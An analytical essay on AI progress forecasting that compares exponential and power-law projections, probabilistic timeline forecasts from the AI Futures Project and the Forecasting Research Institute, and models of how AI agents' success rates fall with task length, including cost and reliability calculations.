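| Multiple of today's level | Years until (1 + t)^4 reaches it | Years until 2^t reaches it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 0.8 | 3.3 |
| 100 | 2.2 | 6.6 |
| 1,000 | 4.6 | 10.0 |
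| 10,000 | 9.0 | 13.3 |
| 94,000 | 16.5 | 16.5 |
| 1 million | 30.6 | 19.9 |
| 1 billion | 177 | 29.9 |

The power law stays ahead until about year 16.5, when both curves reach roughly 94,000 times the starting level. The power law is therefore the more optimistic forecast for every level below that, even though it is supposedly the slower one. If the quantity were a time horizon starting at one hour, the curves would cross at a horizon of about 45 years of full-time work, which is longer than almost any task people ask about.

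Changing the doubling time moves the crossing a long way:

| Doubling time of the exponential | When it overtakes (1 + t)^4 | Level at the crossing |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 12 months | 16.5 years | 94,000 |
| 7 months | 7 years | 4,096 |
| 4 months | 2.3 years | 117 |
| 2 months | ahead from the start | none |

All four rows compare the same power law with an exponential. Which forecast is ahead depends on the constants and the level of interest, so a reader can't determine it from the types of curve alone.

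A forecast published in November 2026 contains a similar reversal. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) estimated when AI companies will have a "superhuman AI researcher". They define it roughly as the point at which a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than employ the best human researchers without AI. One method extends the recent trend in AI's research taste, its skill at judging which ideas are worth pursuing, as a straight line and gives July or September 2027. Another uses an exponential to extend the speed-up that AI company staff report in their own work and gives mid-2028, most of a year later than the straight line. These results don't contradict each other, because the two methods track different quantities with different thresholds.

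### Forecasts given as probabilities

Most forecasters give a probability that an event will have happened by each date, rather than committing to a single curve. For these forecasts, the counterpart of "ahead at every date" is first-order stochastic dominance. Forecast A dominates forecast B if A's probability is at least as high as B's for every date and higher for at least one. Every percentile of A, including its 10% date, median and 90% date, then comes no later than the same percentile of B.

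Two forecasts can share a median without either dominating the other:

| Chance that the event has happened by the end of | 2028 | 2030 | 2035 | 2045 | 2060 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Forecast A | 1% | 5% | 50% | 95% | 99% |
| Forecast B | 15% | 25% | 50% | 70% | 80% |

Arrival by 2030 is five times as likely under B as under A. But B also leaves a 20% chance that the event still won't have happened by 2060, compared with 1% under A. B is therefore the more optimistic forecast for someone planning for 2030, and A for someone planning for 2060.

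Forecasters who publish only one date hide these differences, and it matters which date they choose. In *AI 2027*, Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) described superhuman AI arriving in 2027, and many readers took that year for their central estimate. They later added a note that 2027 had been their most likely single year and that their medians were somewhat later. The most likely year comes before the median when a forecast has a long tail of late dates. The AI Futures Project, the group behind the scenario, expects such a tail partly because compute and the number of human researchers will probably grow more slowly in later years, which spreads the remaining probability over more years.

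A forecast's tail can also change a lot when its centre barely moves. For Brendan Halstead, one of the group's forecasters, the model gave a 70% chance of automated coding by January 2030 and nearly 90% by January 2035. He found this too confident and lowered the figures to 60% and 80%. The second change nearly doubles the chance that automated coding has not arrived by January 2035, from just over 10% to 20%.

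### The naive argument, premise by premise

Whether a forecast rests on a power law or an exponential can depend on the variable used. Kaplan and colleagues' power law in compute, for example, becomes an exponential in time once compute grows exponentially. The naive argument's first two premises may therefore be correct about which law each forecast rests on, but only for a given choice of variable. From these premises, it concludes that a forecast resting on an exponential must be more optimistic than one resting on a power law.

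In August 2026, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) used both kinds of law to forecast when AI would become an "automated coder", the point at which the leading AI company would rather lay off its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. One method uses the speed-up that AI gives to programmers. Kokotajlo's central guess was that AI made them twice as fast, that the gain (the speed-up minus 1) doubled every five months, and that an automated coder would correspond to a 20-fold speed-up. The gain then has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, giving a forecast of May 2028.

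Another method uses the revenue of the leading AI company. The AI Futures Project models this revenue as an exponential function of the ECI, which in its model rises with the logarithm of effective compute. An exponential of a logarithm is a power law, so revenue is a power law in effective compute. Revenue has grown tenfold for every 15 ECI points. If tenfold more compute also adds 15 points, as Epoch AI's data suggest, the exponent is about 1.

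These two methods and a third, based on METR's time horizons, gave similar dates for an automated coder. The same people chose the constants for all three, which makes the agreement less impressive. They tried not to look at the results while choosing, but Lifland had seen results from a simplified version of the first method. Still, a power law and an exponential gave about the same date once each had a path over time.

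The third premise, that exponentials outgrow power laws, is true, but it only establishes which law is eventually ahead. The argument also needs its two unstated premises: that both laws relate the same input to the same output, and that the date of interest comes after they cross. Kaplan's loss curve and METR's time horizons don't meet the first, because they share neither an input nor an output. The second is false for the first 16 years of the example above. But both premises can hold. If two forecasters use the same scaling law, and one expects compute to quadruple every year while the other expects it to grow as the square of time, the first will be more optimistic about any sufficiently distant date. So the argument is invalid as stated, but its conclusion can still be true, and forecasters can check whether it is with their own numbers.

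Ord is a well-known pessimist about returns to compute, but in the Forethought essay that presents the scaling paradox, he considers it possible that a few more years of inefficient scaling will be enough to produce systems that can improve themselves. He also sees the inefficiency as a hint that much better methods exist, since people learn to think without reading an internet's worth of text.

### What two forecasts need in common

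Five conditions make a comparison meaningful:

- Both forecasts predict the same output, measured in the same way.
- Both have the same input, or each states how its input will change over time.
- Both concern the same event under the same conditions.
- The comparison names a date or a level.
- Each forecast states its uncertainty.

The first condition is stricter than it looks, because measures with the same name can differ. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (November 2026), compares METR's horizons with data on how people at OpenAI and Google use AI in their own work. Both can be used to estimate how long a task AI completes with 80% success. Between June and October 2026, OpenAI's internal figure grew much more slowly than *AI 2027* or an extension of METR's trend would predict. Naam concludes that the forecasts are wrong, but they may be roughly right about tasks a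 program can score and wrong about messier work. A forecaster could then be optimistic about one horizon and pessimistic about the other.

The word "timelines" is even more ambiguous. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Zvi Mowshowitz lists six events that people may be predicting when they give a timeline, including the arrival of an AI system with particular abilities, AI taking over AI research, and the death of every human being. These events could be years apart, and some may never happen.

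The conditions a forecast assumes can matter as much as its definitions. Suppose a forecaster gives an event a 50% chance by 2028 if nobody slows AI down, and sees a 30% chance of a slowdown that would delay the event beyond 2028. The unconditional forecast is then 0.7 × 50%, or 35%. A reader who compares the 50% with someone else's unconditional 35% will think the two forecasters disagree when they don't. The AI Futures Project found this problem in its own work. Its supplementary materials had implied that its dates allowed for deliberate slowdowns, while some of its forecasters assumed there would be none. Since August 2026, all its forecasts have assumed that AI develops as fast as is technically feasible.

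The condition in a conditional forecast can also be evidence about how fast AI is progressing. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* warns that people who ask a conditional question usually want to know what the condition would cause, which an ordinary conditional forecast may not tell them. For example, governments might decide against slowing AI down because it turned out to be unimpressive. A forecast for worlds "without a slowdown" could then include many worlds with slow progress, even though a slowdown would itself delay AI.

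### An automated coder in 2028 and AGI in 2050

Two prominent forecasts from spring 2026 seem to be about 20 years apart. One is from the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). The other is from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), which reports a survey of AI experts and superforecasters (people with an excellent forecasting record).

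| | AI Futures Project | Forecasting Research Institute |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Event | automated coder | most of the survey panel agrees that AGI (artificial general intelligence) exists |
| Range of work | software engineering | every mainly non-physical occupation |
| Standard | a company would rather lose its engineers than its AI | better than 90% of professionals, on at least 90% of useful tasks |
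| Explicit cost limit | none | five times the cost of equivalent human labour |
| Condition | unclear whether the dates allow for deliberate slowdowns | the panel agrees before 2100 |
| Median date | mid-2028 (Kokotajlo), mid-2030 (Lifland) | 2050 (experts), 2047 (superforecasters) |

The two sets of dates are compatible because AI could replace programmers in 2028 but not outperform most lawyers, accountants and managers at an acceptable price until 2050.

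The survey's dates also look earlier than they are because they assume that the panel will agree before 2100. The median expert gave an 80% chance of that and, if it happens, a 25% chance of agreement by 2039, 50% by 2050 and 75% by 2065. Multiplying by 0.8 gives overall chances of about 20%, 40% and 60% by those years, which puts an even chance at around 2057. This is a rough calculation because it combines the medians of separate questions.

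Predicting what a panel will agree on also differs from predicting what AI will do. The Forecasting Research Institute had to revise an earlier report on the same panel, *Introducing LEAP*, after an error involving a question of this kind.

Some of the gap is a real disagreement, however. The AI Futures Project also forecasts "top-expert-dominating AI", which is at least as good as the best human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. That is much closer to the survey's AGI and in some ways more demanding. In November 2026, Lifland and colleagues gave it a 35 to 65% chance of arriving before 2028 if no one deliberately slows AI down substantially, while the experts' figures imply about a 20% chance of AGI by 2039. A slowdown could explain this difference by itself only if it had a 43 to 69% chance of happening and lasted more than a decade. The survey's cost limit and the need for the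 panel to agree might explain part of the difference, but probably not all of it.

One forecast can be more optimistic than another about one milestone and less optimistic about the next. A commenter on *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* describes views close to Lifland's on two milestones, but expects the automated coder earlier than Lifland does and top-expert-dominating AI later.

### Which side has the better evidence?

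One question in the same survey can be compared directly with a trend because it uses METR's measure and specifies a time horizon of eight hours at 80% reliability. The experts' median date for reaching that level was 2030, and the superforecasters' was 2028. For the end of 2026, the experts predicted 3.4 hours and the superforecasters 3.5. On 8 May, while the survey was still open, METR put Claude Mythos Preview at 3 hours and 6 minutes.

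Getting from there to eight hours takes 1.4 doublings, or less than ten months even at the old pace of one doubling every seven months, so the trend reaches eight hours around the beginning of 2027. The experts' figure for the end of 2026 roughly matched that pace, since the longest horizon when the survey opened was 1.5 hours. Their 2030 date therefore implies a sharp slowdown after 2026, with the next 1.2 doublings taking at least three years. Mythos nearly reached their end-of-2026 figure more than seven months early, so even their near-term forecast was probably too low. Their later dates may be too late as well, though this is only weak evidence about how long AI will take to master every office job.

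The dates from November 2026 have a different weakness. Lifland's median for a superhuman AI researcher moved from about 2030 to 2027 in less than three months, mainly because of a single METR report on Anthropic. METR estimated that capabilities at the company were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI had caused most of the acceleration. Anthropic redacted the most important evidence, according to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026).

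OpenAI published richer data the same month and found, on a similar metric, only a small increase in its own rate of progress, although its staff valued AI assistance highly. Whether progress appears to be accelerating also depends on which models are included. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz accepts that someone who looked only at released models could see one jump, at Mythos, and otherwise no change of pace, but he thinks the unreleased models make the acceleration clear.

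Even with its most aggressive settings, the AI Futures Project's model had put the chance of an acceleration this large by November 2026 below 4%. Progress may be faster than expected, but the result is also a reason to suspect that the estimate is too high. Lifland and colleagues looked for the flaw in their model and reached no firm conclusion. Mowshowitz, who shares many of their worries, puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%. That caution seems sensible because the evidence comes mainly from one company and outsiders can't check it, and an even lower probability would be easy to defend.

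### Optimism about ability without optimism about price

Ord points out in *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?* (December 2025) that METR tries to find the longest tasks a model can manage and doesn't limit spending to what would make commercial sense. METR's trend could therefore continue even if the work becomes too expensive to be worth buying.

Ord measures an agent's hourly cost, which is the cost of running it on a task divided by the hours a skilled person would need for that task. If the horizon and the cost per task both triple every year, the hourly cost stays the same. If the cost per task grows faster than the horizon, AI becomes less competitive with people even as it becomes more capable.

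He read the costs off a chart that METR published with its evaluation of GPT-5. Each model has a "sweet spot", the task length at which its hourly cost is lowest.

| Worker | Task | Cost per hour of human work replaced |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Grok 4 | at its sweet spot | $0.40 |
| Grok 4 | near its longest tasks | $13 |
| GPT-5 | about 45 minutes | $13 |
| GPT-5 | about 2 hours | $120 |
| o3 | at its sweet spot | $40 |
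| o3 | about 1.5 hours, its full horizon | $350 |
| Human software engineer | any length | $120 |

GPT-5 costs about $10 to run on a task that takes a person 45 minutes and $240 on one that takes two hours. The second task is 2.7 times as long but costs nearly 25 times as much. Over that range, cost grows roughly as the 3.3rd power of task length, so GPT-5, which is a single point on METR's exponential, itself follows a power law with steeply diminishing returns.

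At the 50% horizon, half the attempts also fail. Including those failures, o3 would cost an average of about $700 for each hour of work it completed successfully, nearly six times the human rate. This would exceed the Forecasting Research Institute's cost limit, but o3 would meet the limit if failed attempts were excluded.

On the chart, models with longer horizons tended to have higher hourly costs. Ord calls this moderate evidence that hourly costs are rising exponentially. The sample is small, though, and judging by METR's page, the prices for OpenAI's reasoning models were estimates. Ord suspects the true costs may be several times lower.

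Prices for a given level of ability also fall after a model's release. On Ord's view, then, the METR trend can correctly predict when an ability first appears but still give too early a date for when businesses will use it. A reply in *The Scaling Sequence discussion thread with Toby Ord* questions whether a task twice as long is worth only twice as much. If a task's value rises faster than its length, customers might accept a rising hourly cost. Even then, a forecast that prices will fall would be more optimistic about cost.

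### Fast progress as good news or bad news

The word "optimist" causes the most confusion in its ordinary sense of someone who expects things to go well. Daniel Kokotajlo is very optimistic by the measures of speed above, with some of the earliest dates of any well-known forecaster, but he thinks the likely result is terrible. When his group moved its forecast to 2027, he wrote that he was "scared, sad, and angry".

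The same combination is common among people who argue from exponentials. *Why The World Is Underestimating AI Progress* compares AI with the first weeks of COVID-19, when a few people who took the doubling time seriously foresaw a pandemic while newspapers pointed to the small number of cases. Their forecast was not optimistic, and the essay's own forecast is only partly so. It predicts enormous economic growth from AI, but also deadly new technologies that the world isn't prepared for.

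Lifland and colleagues conclude from their early dates that the whole industry should pause, or at least slow down substantially, and that an international agreement should follow. They argue that companies aren't on track to make a superhuman AI researcher safe, and that China could probably steal the method for training one. Paul Christiano, an OpenAI board member speaking for himself, has also called for a pause until safety and security are much better. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, takes a milder position. His second essay on pacing the frontier lists five parts that AI legislation should have, according to Mowshowitz in *AI #197*.

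Critics of these alarms mostly dispute how fast AI will advance. The sceptics in Mother Jones take the risks of AI seriously but doubt a runaway explosion. They point out that recent gains came with huge increases in money and computing power that may not continue, and that success on tests has been easier to see than effects in the real economy. If they are right, there is less need for an emergency pause. But someone could accept their slower dates and still want regulation, or accept the early dates and oppose a pause because it would delay the benefits.

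Others welcome speed because of those benefits. Sam Altman has written of a "glorious future" with superintelligence. Ord mentions the hope that AI could bring forward discoveries that would take human researchers centuries. The "AI optimists" described in Axios' *AI industry's exponential faith throws a curve* expect AI to begin building itself, which Kokotajlo fears.

People also disagree about whether slow progress would be good news. *Exponential AI takeoff is a myth* argues that limits on compute, algorithms, data and experiments will turn AI's growth into a logistic curve that levels off near the ability of a very intelligent person. It welcomes this because slower progress reduces the danger and gives society time to adapt. One commenter agrees about the logistic curve but expects it to level off far above human ability, which would remove most of the reassurance. The sceptics in Axios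 fear that if AI progress stalls after trillions of dollars of investment, it could set off a global financial crisis.

Among the groups surveyed by the Forecasting Research Institute, faster expectations went with more hope:

| Group | Median date for an eight-hour horizon at 80% | Share expecting AI to have a positive effect on the US over 20 years |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Superforecasters | 2028 | 69.8% |
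| Experts | 2030 | 57.5% |
| General public | 2037 | 42.0% |

Three groups are too few to establish a general link, and Kokotajlo and Christiano are clear exceptions. The answers are also mixed within each group. For example, more than two-thirds of the experts expect AI to make people worse at forming meaningful relationships, though most expect its overall effect to be positive.

Beliefs about outcomes can also affect when AI milestones arrive, because governments or companies may slow progress down if enough people regard fast progress as bad news. The AI Futures Project's forecast of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 applies only if no such slowdown occurs, so a delay caused by one would not refute the forecast.

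## How success falls as tasks get longer

In the long run, an exponential forecast is more optimistic than a power law for quantities that rise, but more pessimistic for falling quantities that we want to stay high. This is because a falling exponential eventually drops below every falling power law.

Here the input variable is task length, and the output variable is an agent's chance of success, which falls as tasks get longer. The 50% time horizon is only one point on that curve. Two agents with the same horizon could have very different chances of success on tasks eight times as long or a tenth as long.

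### A half-life for AI agents

In *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025), Ord proposed that an agent runs the same risk of failing in every minute of a task. This risk is called the hazard rate: the chance of failing in the next moment, given that the agent hasn't failed yet. If it is constant, the chance of success on a task of length t is

S(t) = 2^(−t/h)

where h is the 50% time horizon. Each additional h halves the chance of success, just as each half-life halves the amount of a radioactive substance. Doubling a task's length therefore squares the chance. An agent with a 50% chance of getting through Monday's work has a 25% chance of getting through Monday's and Tuesday's.

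The exponential model treats a task as a chain of steps in which a single failure ruins the task. Ord fitted exponentials to METR's success rates for six agents, and they fit the data about as well as METR's own curves, with one adjustable number instead of two. The model also predicts that the 80% horizon is 0.32 times the 50% horizon. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, METR's figures were 15 and 59 minutes, a ratio of 0.25. However, Ord did not run a formal test, and the human results didn't fit. People succeeded about half the time on tasks of an hour and a half. With a constant failure rate over time, they would succeed 6% of the time at 12 hours, but their success rate was still above 20%.

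In *Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler*, Holmes and Schmitt (2026) tested the same shape on 50 problems from a website for computational mathematics. For each AI system, they sorted the problems into six groups by human solving time and fitted an exponential to the average success rates. The median R² was 0.92, but values ranged from 0.47 for GPT-5.1 to 0.99 for GPT-5.4. They had to drop groups in which a system solved nothing. These groups probably contain the longest problems, where different curves would diverge most.

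### Hamilton's Weibull curve

In January 2026, Gus Hamilton (2026) fitted METR's data with a Weibull curve, which lets the hazard change as the task goes on. In terms of the 50% horizon, it is

S(t) = 2^(−(t/h)^k)

When k = 1, this is Ord's model. When k is below 1, the hazard falls as the task goes on, in proportion to t^(k−1). For example, if k is 0.6, the hazard ten hours into a task is 40% of what it was after one hour.

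Hamilton estimated that k was below 1 for every model. It was between about 0.6 and 0.9 for the leading models, and about 0.37 for people. Better models had lower hazards throughout, but k showed no clear relationship with model size. Hamilton warns that the data are limited, especially for older models that failed almost immediately.

The Weibull and METR's curve both have two adjustable numbers, and they fitted about equally well. The Weibull fitted better for seven models and METR's curve for seven others, and a combined analysis slightly favoured METR's. METR (2026) later compared a wider range of curves by predicting results on each family of tasks from results on all the others. The Weibull did about as well as METR's standard curve, and both did slightly worse than a version that gives every model the same slope.

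Ord accepted Hamilton's result within two weeks, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*. He was convinced because k was significantly below 1 for every model. A better fit alone would not have persuaded him, since the Weibull has an extra adjustable number. The agreement across models is weaker evidence than it may seem, because they attempted largely the same tasks, and a peculiarity of those tasks could push every estimate in the same direction.

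Suppose an agent has a 50% horizon of one hour. On an eight-hour task, the constant-hazard model gives it a 2^(−8), or 0.4%, chance of success. A Weibull with k = 0.6 gives 2^(−3.48), or about 9%. On a six-minute task, the constant-hazard model gives 93% and the Weibull 84%. The curves cross at the horizon, so the Weibull gives a higher chance of success on tasks longer than an hour and a lower chance on shorter ones. The size of the difference depends on k. With k = 0.9, the top of Hamilton's range for leading models, the Weibull gives only a 1% chance on the eight-hour task.

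### Which curve has a power-law tail?

A Weibull with k below 1 is a stretched exponential, which falls more slowly than an ordinary exponential but eventually faster than any power law. Its long tail is therefore not a power law, although some discussion of Hamilton's result has described it as one. The negative logarithm of the chance of success grows as t^k for the Weibull but only as log t for a power law, and every positive power of t eventually overtakes log t.

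METR's own curve is the one with a power-law tail. It is logistic in the logarithm of task length, with a slope β:

S(t) = 1/(1 + e^(−β(log h − log t))) = 1/(1 + (t/h)^β)

When t is much larger than h, the 1 in the denominator hardly matters, so S(t) ≈ (h/t)^β.

The table uses a one-hour horizon and β = 1, which roughly matches Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 50% and 80% horizons.

| Task length | Constant hazard | Weibull, k = 0.6 | METR's curve, β = 1 |
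| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 6 minutes | 93% | 84% | 91% |
| 1 hour | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 8 hours | 0.4% | 9% | 11% |
| 40 hours | 1 in a trillion | 1 in 570 | 1 in 41 |
| 160 hours | practically zero | 1 in 2 million | 1 in 161 |

The success rates predicted by the Weibull and METR's curve are close at eight hours but differ by a factor of about 13,000 at 160 hours, a month of full-time work. METR's data can't show which is right at that length, because no task in its suite is longer than 30 hours. Results on the longer tasks in the suite are also erratic. *How to game the METR plot* points out that Claude 3.7 Sonnet succeeded on about 60% of tasks between one and two hours long, and on none between two and four hours. No smooth curve with a single slope falls that abruptly, and METR's curve put the model's horizon at 59 minutes.

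Failures on easy tasks also affect the estimates for hard ones, because one slope has to fit both. METR's curve predicts almost certain success on very short tasks, so a few unexpected failures there flatten the whole curve. When METR changed all of Claude Opus 4.6's results on tasks under 15 minutes to successes, the model's 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though the altered results were better. Its 80% horizon nearly doubled, to over two hours.

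### A mixture of tasks can imitate a declining hazard

k can be below 1 even if agents don't become less likely to fail as they get further into a task. Suppose half of all tasks are easy, half are hard, and an agent's hazard is constant within each task. On one-hour tasks, it succeeds 90% of the time on the easy ones and 10% on the hard ones, or 50% overall. On two-hour tasks, it succeeds 81% of the time on the easy ones and 1% on the hard ones, or 41% overall. A single constant hazard would give 25%. The hazard seems to decline only because most successes on longer tasks come from the easy ones.

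Ord mentioned this possibility in a 2025 footnote. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, proves that curves like Hamilton's and METR's can't rule it out, and uses repeated runs to look for a genuine decline in hazard within tasks. In the example, the chance that two separate attempts at a one-hour task both succeed is 41%, the same as the chance that one attempt at a two-hour task succeeds. The two chances are equal whenever hazards are constant within tasks. If hazards declined, an agent would be less likely to fail in the second hour of a task than in a fresh first hour, so one attempt at a two-hour task would succeed more often than both of two attempts at a one-hour task.

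In METR's data, Zhao found no model with clear evidence of a declining hazard. For five leading models on METR's first task suite, the hazard appeared to rise. On the second suite, that result disappeared when Zhao used only tasks that people had completed under timed conditions. The test also relies on assumptions that can't be verified from the data, including that separate runs are independent and that the mix of easy and hard tasks is the same at every length. Zhao's paper is a single-author preprint, and AI assistants did much of the mathematics, so the rising hazard is far from established.

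Hamilton's curve is still a reasonable summary of how success varies with length across METR's tasks. But Ord's conclusion that hazards decline "as a task goes on" needs more evidence than a good fit to that curve. Whether hazards decline within a task matters when someone divides up work. If they do, handing an eight-hour task to a fresh agent every hour would cut the chance of success from 9% to 0.4%, because all eight one-hour stretches would have to succeed. With constant hazards, the handovers would make no difference.

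### High reliability

Many uses of AI require much better odds than 50%. For an agent with a one-hour horizon at 50%, the longest tasks it could do more reliably are:

| Required chance of success | Constant hazard | Weibull, k = 0.6 | METR's curve, β = 1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 80% | 19 minutes | 9 minutes | 15 minutes |
| 90% | 9 minutes | 2.6 minutes | 6.7 minutes |
| 99% | 52 seconds | 3 seconds | 36 seconds |

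In this example, the Weibull's 99% horizon is about a twelfth as long as the one from METR's curve. Ord puts the ratio at a twentieth for the fitted curves and concludes that 99% horizons are very uncertain. He slightly prefers the Weibull because he finds it more plausible in advance, not because of the data.

The choice of curve also changes the predicted arrival of reliable agents. METR found that the 50% and 80% horizons double at nearly the same rate, about every seven months. If horizons at every level of reliability keep that pace, a constant hazard predicts that the 99% horizon will reach one hour 3.6 years later than the 50% horizon, while the Weibull predicts a gap of 5.9 years.

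Even 80% horizons are hard to estimate. In *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, Moss (2026) estimated that Claude 3.7 Sonnet had an 80% chance of completing a 21-minute task of typical difficulty. For a task picked at random from all those of the same length, the 80% horizon was only 0.8 minutes, because such tasks vary so much in difficulty. METR staff replied that their figure of 15 minutes already averages over easy and hard tasks. One of them had built a similar model whose 80% horizons for recent systems were about twice METR's, so the disagreement seems to come largely from how each model handles noisy estimates of how long tasks take humans.

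### Repeated attempts and the cost of checking

An agent that usually fails can still be useful if someone can rerun it until it succeeds. When attempts are independent, the average number needed is one divided by the chance of success. Suppose each attempt at the eight-hour task costs $20 to run and takes a person an hour to check, at $120 an hour.

| | Constant hazard | Weibull, k = 0.6 | METR's curve, β = 1 |
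| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Attempts per success | 256 | 11 | 9 |
| Cost with free automatic checks | $5,120 | about $220 | $180 |
| Cost with human checks | about $36,000 | about $1,560 | $1,260 |

Paying a person to do the whole task would cost $960. Under a constant hazard, the agent is too expensive whether software or a person checks the result. Under the other two curves, it is much cheaper than a person if software can do the checking, and more expensive if a person has to. Cheaper computing would hardly change the cost when a person checks, because most of it is human time.

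These figures include failed attempts and review, as *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) recommends for any cost per success. The figures may still be too low, because failures can cost more to run than successes. In Holmes and Schmitt's data, the median failed attempt used about 2.5 times as many tokens as the median successful one.

Retrying is also less useful when tasks differ in difficulty. If the agent had a 50% chance on every one-hour task, ten attempts would produce at least one success 99.9% of the time. With the mixture of easy and hard tasks, this falls to 83%, because the agent keeps failing on many of the hard ones. A 9% success rate on eight-hour tasks could mean that the agent has a 9% chance on each task, or that it always succeeds on 9% of tasks and never on the rest, in which case retrying wouldn't help.

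Real agents fall between these extremes. *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (2026) reports that agents succeeded at least once in ten runs on about 78% of tasks, but in all ten on only about 36%. *One Success Isn't Reliability* (2026) ran models 20 times on each of 507 business tasks. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 58% of single attempts, and its estimated chance of succeeding 20 times in a row on a random task was 47%. If its chance of success were 58% on every task, a streak of 20 would have a probability of about 1 in 50,000. Astra's success therefore depends mostly on which task it gets, which limits how much retrying can help. Kimi K3 succeeded at least once on 94% of tasks but had only an 18% chance of 20 successes in a row, so retrying can help it much more if there is a good way to check its results.

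Checking the work in stages can help far more than repeating the whole task. Suppose the eight-hour task splits into eight one-hour pieces, and a person can check each piece in an eighth of the time it takes to check the whole. All three curves give a 50% chance of success at one hour, so each piece takes two attempts on average. Sixteen short attempts and their checks cost about $280, compared with $960 for a person. With the mixture of easy and hard pieces, the average rises to 5.6 attempts per piece and the total cost to about $780. These savings depend on catching each mistake in the piece where it occurs, which is difficult when a wrong assumption in the first hour causes no visible problem until the eighth.
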